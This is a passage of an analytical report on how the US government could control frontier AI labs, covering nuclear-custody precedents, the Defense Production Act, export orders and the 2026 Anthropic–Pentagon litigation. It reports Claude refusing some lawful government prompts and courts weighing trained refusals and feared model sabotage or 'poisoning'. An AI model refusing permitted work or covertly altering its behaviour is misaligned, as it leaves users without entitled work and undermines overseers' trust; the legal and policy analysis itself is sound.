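The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic about the locks. "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," they argued. Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in his Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it, even after a surprise attack, or an enemy might be tempted to strike first. It must also never go off by accident or without authorization. Most measures that help with one make the other harder. For instance, giving field commanders authority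 in advance makes the arsenal more likely to survive a first strike but also makes unauthorized use more likely. Eisenhower accepted that risk and let some commanders use nuclear weapons without his explicit approval in certain situations.

Feaver doesn't think better locks would be enough to ensure control. He ranks the hardware below the rules for using it, such as who holds the codes, and ranks both below the people involved, whom he calls "wetware". If superiors impose controls that stop subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates find ways around them, and the superiors may not know. He calls this the paradox of control. It resembles a result in Aghion and Tirole's model, where closer oversight leads an agent to share less. The paradox would apply to a lab whose engineers need a government code to fix each fault.

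### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The biggest gap in the analogy is that the government never had to take a finished bomb away from a contractor. Its custody disputes were with its own military and allies, and DuPont defied it mainly by leaving. This history is very useful for understanding how a state can keep contractors from gaining control, but much less so for understanding how it can take control from companies that already have it, as frontier labs do.

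Public ownership was also cheap in 1946, because the government had already paid for the plants and DuPont could go back to making nylon and other products. Private investors have paid for frontier AI, and the models are most of what the leading labs have to sell. A lab is therefore less likely than DuPont to leave the field voluntarily, but it has much more reason to resist handing over its technology. Just compensation was a minor clause in 1946, but paying it would now be one of the largest costs of a takeover.

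Physical custody worked because officials could count what they owned. In April 1947 the country had material for about 13 bombs. By 1959 it had more than 12,000 weapons, but each was still in one place at a time, and a civilian who held a capsule could be fairly sure that nobody else had it. A model's weights can be copied, so holding one copy doesn't show that nobody else has another. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that's true, the government could take custody of a system that a rival already has.

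Chips may be the closest equivalent to fissionable material. They are expensive, only a few companies make them, and the large data centers that house them are hard to hide. Congress could copy the 1946 exception for small research facilities by taking over only the sites big enough to train a superintelligence within a reasonable time. This would control the training of models better than their use, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

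Coded locks carry over less well to AI. A bomb has only one important command, so a code can separate authorized from unauthorized use almost completely. An AI system takes open-ended instructions, so the same official could use a valid login to ask it to design a vaccine or to compile a list of the president's critics. A lock could keep out unauthorized users, but someone would still have to judge the requests of authorized ones.

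The comparison is more encouraging on expertise. In 1948 Bradbury thought the military incapable of looking after the bombs, but by 1950 it had about 1,500 trained people doing most of that work. A government could probably train a similar corps to run AI systems. But that corps would have to keep learning from the lab, because developers keep changing their models. Bombs could be stored once they were finished, and they became easier to handle over the 1950s.

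The pressure to delegate would probably be at least as strong with AI. Civilian custody of the bomb ended largely because officials feared that asking for permission would take too long. An AI that defended computer networks might have to respond in seconds, and each failed exercise would be a reason to let it, or its operators, act without waiting for an official.

The nuclear system also does little to restrain the president. Feaver notes that the military trains its members to refuse illegal orders, but the locks and codes exist to confirm that an order is authentic. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that one person alone can order the use of the weapons, yet Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any single person from using a superintelligence unchecked.

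## What legal powers does the US government have over the labs?

Congress has written no law for frontier AI comparable to its 1946 law for the atomic bomb, so a president who wanted control over a lab in December 2026 would have to use statutes meant for steel, aluminum, patents and exports. These give the government fairly strong powers to stop activities and to buy what a lab already sells, but much weaker powers to tell a lab what to build.

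### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the routine use of the Act's main section from a much broader, largely untested power.

The routine tool is the priority order, which would require a lab to serve the government before its other customers, using the same model they get. Agencies regularly issue these orders, including for software, and their legality isn't in doubt. A priority order covers only one of the six decision rights, use, and it normally leaves the lab's terms in place.

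The broader power lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since.

Before allocating a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must also find that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips probably meet this test more easily than a model does, since a model can serve another customer without running out. By assigning a cloud company's chips to a national project, the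 government might therefore be able to make one training run possible and prevent another, though no president has tried this.

The government's legal authority is disputed when it wants something a lab doesn't sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have maintained that the government can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly and did not. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts are also wary of agencies that claim vast powers from vague statutes, and the Supreme Court recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds.

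A court's decision is harder to predict if the government demands the same model without the lab's restrictions on use. The Pentagon probably wanted this when it threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. The government could argue that the weights are identical and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic could argue that a model without its restrictions is a product it doesn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government on this question. A lab that had already relaxed the same restrictions for a few customers would have a weaker case, because it could no longer call the unrestricted version a new product.

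Forcing a lab to retrain a model would be a bigger step, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which gives the government an argument. But the lab could reply that its training choices are expression, so an order to change them would violate the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute.

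A lab that received a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The government may not need to issue one. Baker observes that having a potential power available is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. Uncertainty about the act is therefore useful to officials, and a lab might give in to a demand that a court would have rejected.

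A separate part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it to make labs report on their training runs, safety tests and weights, under an order that Trump later rescinded. Reporting would help officials judge when to use their powers, but it doesn't transfer any of the six decision rights.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on December 11, 2026. Congress extended it from September 30 in a stopgap spending law, through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Another lapse is quite possible, since the act lapsed in October and November 2025. At the time, Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* advised companies that agencies could not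 issue new priority contracts during a lapse but could arguably place orders under some existing ones.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The limit would be modest in practice because the president declares national emergencies himself.

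### Seizing a lab without Congress

The original act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use, so applying it to an AI model that the whole government would use seems a stretch.

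A president could try to seize a lab without relying on a statute, as Truman did with the steel industry. In April 1952, with a strike about to stop production during the Korean War, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The requisition power was still in force, but the government considered it too cumbersome for the emergency. At Sawyer's request, the companies' presidents stayed in charge of the mills and ran them on the government's behalf.

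The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that Truman had needed authority from Congress to seize the steel mills, and he returned them. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947.

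A president who seized a lab would face a similar objection, because Congress let the requisition power expire. Government lawyers could reply that *Youngstown* grew out of a domestic wage dispute, while stopping a foreign power from stealing a superintelligence is much closer to fighting a war. Some judges might accept that, especially during an attack, but the Court ruled against Truman even though he argued that soldiers in Korea depended on the steel.

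Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks and returned them in working order. In the same time, a government that seized a lab could copy its weights many times, and a court that ordered their return could not be sure of recovering every copy. *Youngstown* therefore protects a lab less than it protects a steel company, even if every judge would apply it. The protection also depends on the president obeying the ruling, as Truman did.

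### What a lawful taking would cost

If Congress authorizes it, the government can take private property for public use under the Fifth Amendment, but it must pay just compensation. Courts usually set compensation at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, so a lab would have a strong claim to compensation if the government took its model weights.

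Anthropic's stock market value gives a rough idea of what it would cost the government to buy a lab. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 20% more than the $1.45 trillion the administration requested for the whole fiscal 2027 defense budget, as reported in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A project that merged the leading labs would have to buy several of them.

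The bill would also depend heavily on the valuation date, which owners and the government would have good reason to dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put Anthropic's shares about 45% above their offer price on December 4, up from 17% at the close of the first day of trading. That implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, about $400 billion more than two weeks earlier.

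The government could reduce the cost by taking less. Courts base compensation on what the owner loses, not what the taker gains, so a government that copied the weights and left the lab its customers might owe far less than $1.75 trillion. No court has yet put a price on a copied frontier model. A temporary takeover could also be cheaper, but not necessarily by much, because the government might have to pay for lost customers, and a lab's customers could switch to a competitor in an afternoon. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved payment for the customers it lost as well as for the building.

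Taking over a whole lab would formally give the government all six decision rights, but not the staff, who could resign the next day. The government usually doesn't have to pay before it takes possession, and the owners would sue for compensation afterward and wait to be paid. A shortage of money would therefore not necessarily prevent a takeover in an emergency.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if defense agencies think publication would harm national security. The order limits release and transfer of the invention for up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation for damage the order causes. A lab can avoid such an order by never applying for a patent, and labs generally protect their weights and best training methods as trade secrets.

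Under the ordinary classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced for it. This excludes a model that a lab builds with private money for private customers. Officials could classify the model once the government starts paying for the work, which gives a national project an advantage over regulating labs from the outside.

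Congress could follow the model of the Atomic Energy Act and make some AI research secret as soon as it is created. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment allows this. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar material.

### The June 2026 export order

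Export controls are the strongest power the government has used against a frontier lab. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the June directive could cover foreigners working in Anthropic's offices.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

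The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. This avoids the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Lutnick cited both a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation aimed at foreign military intelligence.

The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), calls it novel to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, when earlier policy had covered only its weights or source code. The department also treated remote access to a model as an export, though it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that access to cloud software was not an export as long as the provider handed over no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act,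 would explicitly grant the power to control remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The restrictions on both models ended on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

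### Stopping a release is easier than directing a use

Officials could stop the release of Fable 5 without understanding how it worked, as long as the company obeyed. But the directive was imprecise and cut off Americans too, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases.

The department gained influence over who could use Mythos 5 by keeping the ban and exempting certain partners. The power to block exports gives the government about this much control over a lab. A lab that wants its license might also agree to change its safeguards. But an export order can't make engineers work on a military problem or do the work well. The Defense Production Act has the same limits, even where a court would uphold an order.

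| Decision right | Strongest federal power in December 2026 | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Allocation of chips or data-center capacity | No president has tried it on AI |
| Release | An export license requirement | It covers foreign nationals, and its legal basis is in dispute |
| Use | Priority orders, and perhaps orders to drop the lab's terms | No court has ruled on the lab's terms |
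| Modify | A compelled contract to retrain the model | This is the weakest reading of the Defense Production Act and raises First Amendment questions |
| Transfer | Export controls on the weights | They can block a transfer abroad but can't make the lab give the government a copy |
| Stop | An export license requirement | It doesn't clearly reach a training run by American staff on American machines |

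The ease of stopping a lab is also dangerous because an administration could use the same kind of letter to punish a lab that had criticized it or refused to help with surveillance. Anthropic was unusually exposed to bad news because it had confidentially filed to sell shares a few weeks before the directive. Lutnick gave no reasons, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was justified or abusive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that almost everything in the public record was secondhand and that even the alleged weakness in the model was disputed.

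### What binds the labs now

Outside an emergency order, very little federal law specifically governs how a lab builds or releases a frontier model. The June 2 executive order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) limits its voluntary testing window to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Officials also help labs choose the trusted partners that get early access to these models.

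BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed officials up to 90 days with a model, that the signed order allows up to 30, and that some industry officials wanted 14. A lab can refuse to give officials any time without violating the order. The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology and never qualify. The order didn't change existing statutory powers, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later.

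The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, covers more risks but is also voluntary. The one-page document commits the companies to four layers of control, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes them:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for instance for biological and chemical threats or for gaining unintended access to computer systems
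- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

None of these layers gives a government official the power to make decisions. The auditor reports to the lab's own board committee, so the accord may improve how a lab governs itself without giving the government much more information. Trump called the approach "self-policing". The text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

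The administration has since added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are settled. The delay matters little if the standards turn out to be good, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to write them. The accord itself sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

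States have gone further than the federal government. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require labs to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. A lab can be legally required to report to a state while its commitments to the White House remain voluntary.

### What Congress could add

Congress could fill most of the gaps in the table. It can regulate interstate business, require licenses and set conditions on them, as it did for nuclear reactors. It would still have to pay for property it took and respect the First Amendment. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk management, stronger corporate governance and outside evaluation. These requirements resemble a compulsory version of the accord.

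Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more government power over the labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

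A power to block training would be the biggest change, because the government could act before a dangerous model exists, not just shortly before its release. The evaluators inside the labs matter too, because the government can't block a risky training run unless someone knows it is risky. Under the proposal, the government still couldn't force a lab to train a system.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic can easily afford assessments that would strain a startup, and a compulsory wait could protect whichever lab is ahead. But the wait and the training block would most often restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the plan amounts to capture depends largely on details such as how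 powerful a model must be before the rules apply and whether companies choose their own evaluators.

The opposite worry, that the government would abuse its power, is at least as serious. Amodei's proposed law would give a blocking power to the executive branch, which restricted two of his company's models without explaining why. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, and to give a judge access to secret details, would make the power harder to abuse. It would also slow officials down, so Congress might let a block take effect immediately and expire unless a court upheld it.

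Legislation would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027, but Republicans have so far endorsed voluntary rules.

### Control without nationalization

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that soft nationalization was the most likely path. It listed thirteen kinds of lever the government could use, including oversight of labs, limits on customers, restrictions on computing power and security rules. It expected officials to use more of them as national security concerns grew, and to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. Its reasons were that American policymakers prefer private competition, that the companies are too big to buy, and that the labs are closely tied to their parent companies' other businesses.

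The events of 2026 support the main prediction. The government restricted customers, gained early access to models and obtained promises about auditors, but did not take ownership of a frontier lab. Taking ownership would also cost more now than in 2024, when the group pointed to parent companies worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic alone is now worth more than that.

However, the government has also given up some controls. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting order, and his administration chose not to enforce a 2025 rule that extended export controls to model weights. The June restrictions lasted 18 days. Both of the year's general measures, the June order and the accord, are voluntary. Judged only by binding federal rules, the government might seem to have had less control in December 2026 than two years earlier.

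Hoefer argues that this can be reconciled with the theory because each one-off decision becomes a precedent, and enough precedents work like a rule even if nobody has written one. OpenAI's behavior is some evidence for this. It agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without needing a letter from the government, while Anthropic's restrictions were still in force. But OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and may have had its own reasons to cooperate, so this one case can't establish that an unwritten rule exists.

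Convergence Analysis also claimed that the government could satisfy its security concerns in nearly all scenarios by combining levers. That seems too strong for a national superintelligence project. Existing powers do much to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public or a rival country. But if the government needs a particular system, with particular safeguards, from people who would rather not build it, more powers to forbid things won't be enough.

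The forecast depends most on how frightened officials become. Political resistance and high prices are good reasons to expect no takeover while Washington treats AI as an important industry. These reasons would be weaker if Congress came to see superintelligence as it saw the atomic bomb. Less than a year after Hiroshima, Congress passed the law that gave the government ownership of the nuclear program.

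## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company that builds a model can limit what the military does with it. The dispute is the best evidence so far about final authority over the use of a frontier model, because the two sides openly disagreed and the court records describe what each of them could actually do. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the dispute under a different statute and ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

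### A contract with two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, which it used through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. By early 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the company's complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

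Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. For about two years the Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

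In the fall of 2025, while discussing a new deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, with no limits set by the vendor. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and according to the complaint, Anthropic had never tested it for either use. These concerns were partly about Claude's limitations, which a better model might overcome. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and improving the model would not remove that objection.

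On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that applied to all vendors.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

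He then made two threats. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and the rest of the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Lin later counted this contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. A negotiator might also have made both threats just to apply as much pressure as possible, but that explanation doesn't support the claim that Anthropic was a danger.

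Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company doing business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this last order.

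Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two procurement statutes. The government's only justification in the case before Lin was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract at the time. In it, Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after the memo's date, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from all systems.

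### What Anthropic could do to a delivered copy

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that the company had no means of doing so. Once Anthropic handed a model to the Pentagon or the main contractor, it could not access, change or shut down the model, or see users' prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

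A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Anthropic told the appeals court the same thing (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

These findings rest mainly on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the government offered no contrary evidence, even though it was running the systems, had begun auditing them for tampering, and had a strong incentive to contradict the company. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but he dropped the claim in his next statement a week later. In later filings, the government said that real-time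 access was not the department's "true concern".

The power to stop a model depends heavily on where the copy runs. In the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it still controlled the service. It could not have done this to the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov, which the government had the practical power to stop.

The two limits were only promises, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an official had asked Claude Gov to search through Americans' messages, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company had formal authority to forbid a use, while the Pentagon had most of the real authority over whether it happened, which reversed their usual positions.

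The Pentagon may still have had good reason to care about a promise it could have broken in secret. If a department obeys its contracts, its lawyers will stop an operation that a contract forbids. A contractual limit therefore restrains an honest government much more than a dishonest one. This is a serious weakness if the limit is meant to prevent abuse, and it also makes the limit a burden on officials acting in good faith.

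RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which media reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that the record does not explain what worried the executive, that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave the episode more weight. In its view, a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

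Michael also said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because officers defending against an attack could not wait for a vendor to respond.

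### Limits in the contract and limits in the training

After the government gave up its claim about interference with deployed models, it argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument. Its ruling depends on what the company can do during training, before the Pentagon has a copy.

The court described how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a statement of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. These trained limits work differently from limits in a contract.

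A contractual limit restricts what the customer may do, but the customer can break it, and the two sides can remove it by signing a new agreement. A limit trained into the model shapes the behavior of every copy without monitoring by the company, and it remains until someone retrains the model, even if the company agrees to waive it. The Pentagon could therefore have obtained its any-lawful-use clause and still received a model that refused some lawful requests.

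This had already happened in a small way in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Lin considered the episode minor because the agency had not been using Claude Gov and nothing suggested it was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit, however, used refusals as evidence for the Pentagon, noting that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

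Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, connected these refusals to the contract dispute. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic is clearly able to do this, but the evidence that it is willing is much weaker. Lin found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

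The Pentagon's own tests offer some protection. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Lin pointed out that the government never showed these tests were inadequate. The tests would probably catch a model that refused common tasks, but they would be less reliable at catching a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, and wars produce many situations that testers have not rehearsed.

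Testing also can't repair a model. If a test reveals an unwanted refusal, the Pentagon can keep using the old version, buy from someone else or ask the vendor to retrain the model. Keeping the old version is a sensible way to get through a crisis, but it would fall further behind with each new release. To fix the model without the vendor, the Pentagon would need the weights, the computing power and people who can retrain a frontier model without damaging its other abilities.

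The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to misuse a model. Anthropic's contract could not have stopped officials from secretly using Claude for mass surveillance, but training Claude to refuse might have, at least until someone found a way around it. The D.C. Circuit saw Claude as a risk because of such trained refusals, but of these limits, only trained refusals could have worked against a government acting in bad faith.

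### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, one of which requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The statutes look similar but word their key elements differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive defense systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
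| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

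Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks by adversaries. Anthropic had argued openly about its limits for months, and she thought a vendor doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly.

Katsas agreed that section 3252 suggests hostile intent is required but found no such requirement in section 4713. He read "manipulate" neutrally, as covering any deliberate control of how a product works. He concluded that training Claude to refuse tasks fits that definition, which made the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The judges held that what mattered under section 4713 was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

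Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Courthouse News. She was concerned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the Pentagon disliked.

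The majority's definition seems very broad. A software company that can cut off customers for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A developer that can send out updates might too. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could presumably designate any of them. The statute still requires officials to find that exclusion is necessary for national security, but a court that defers to them on that question will rarely stop them.

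The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement, because the courts also differed on why the government had acted. Lin ruled that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in a memo that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and the president and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, noting that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy for AI safety.

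Both conclusions could be partly right because the courts judged different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A dispute over military uses can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop as well.

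The courts also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon about urgency and alternatives. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since the Pentagon controlled when it installed new models and faced no emergency. She found that the record addressed less drastic options only in boilerplate. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to respond afterward was enough and accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over reviewing its uses of Claude system by system. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of "judicial management" of military AI during an active conflict.

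### Where the case stands

The two rulings together leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department, but they can use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can still buy it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That seems doubtful, because the ruling could affect every company that builds restrictions into its software.

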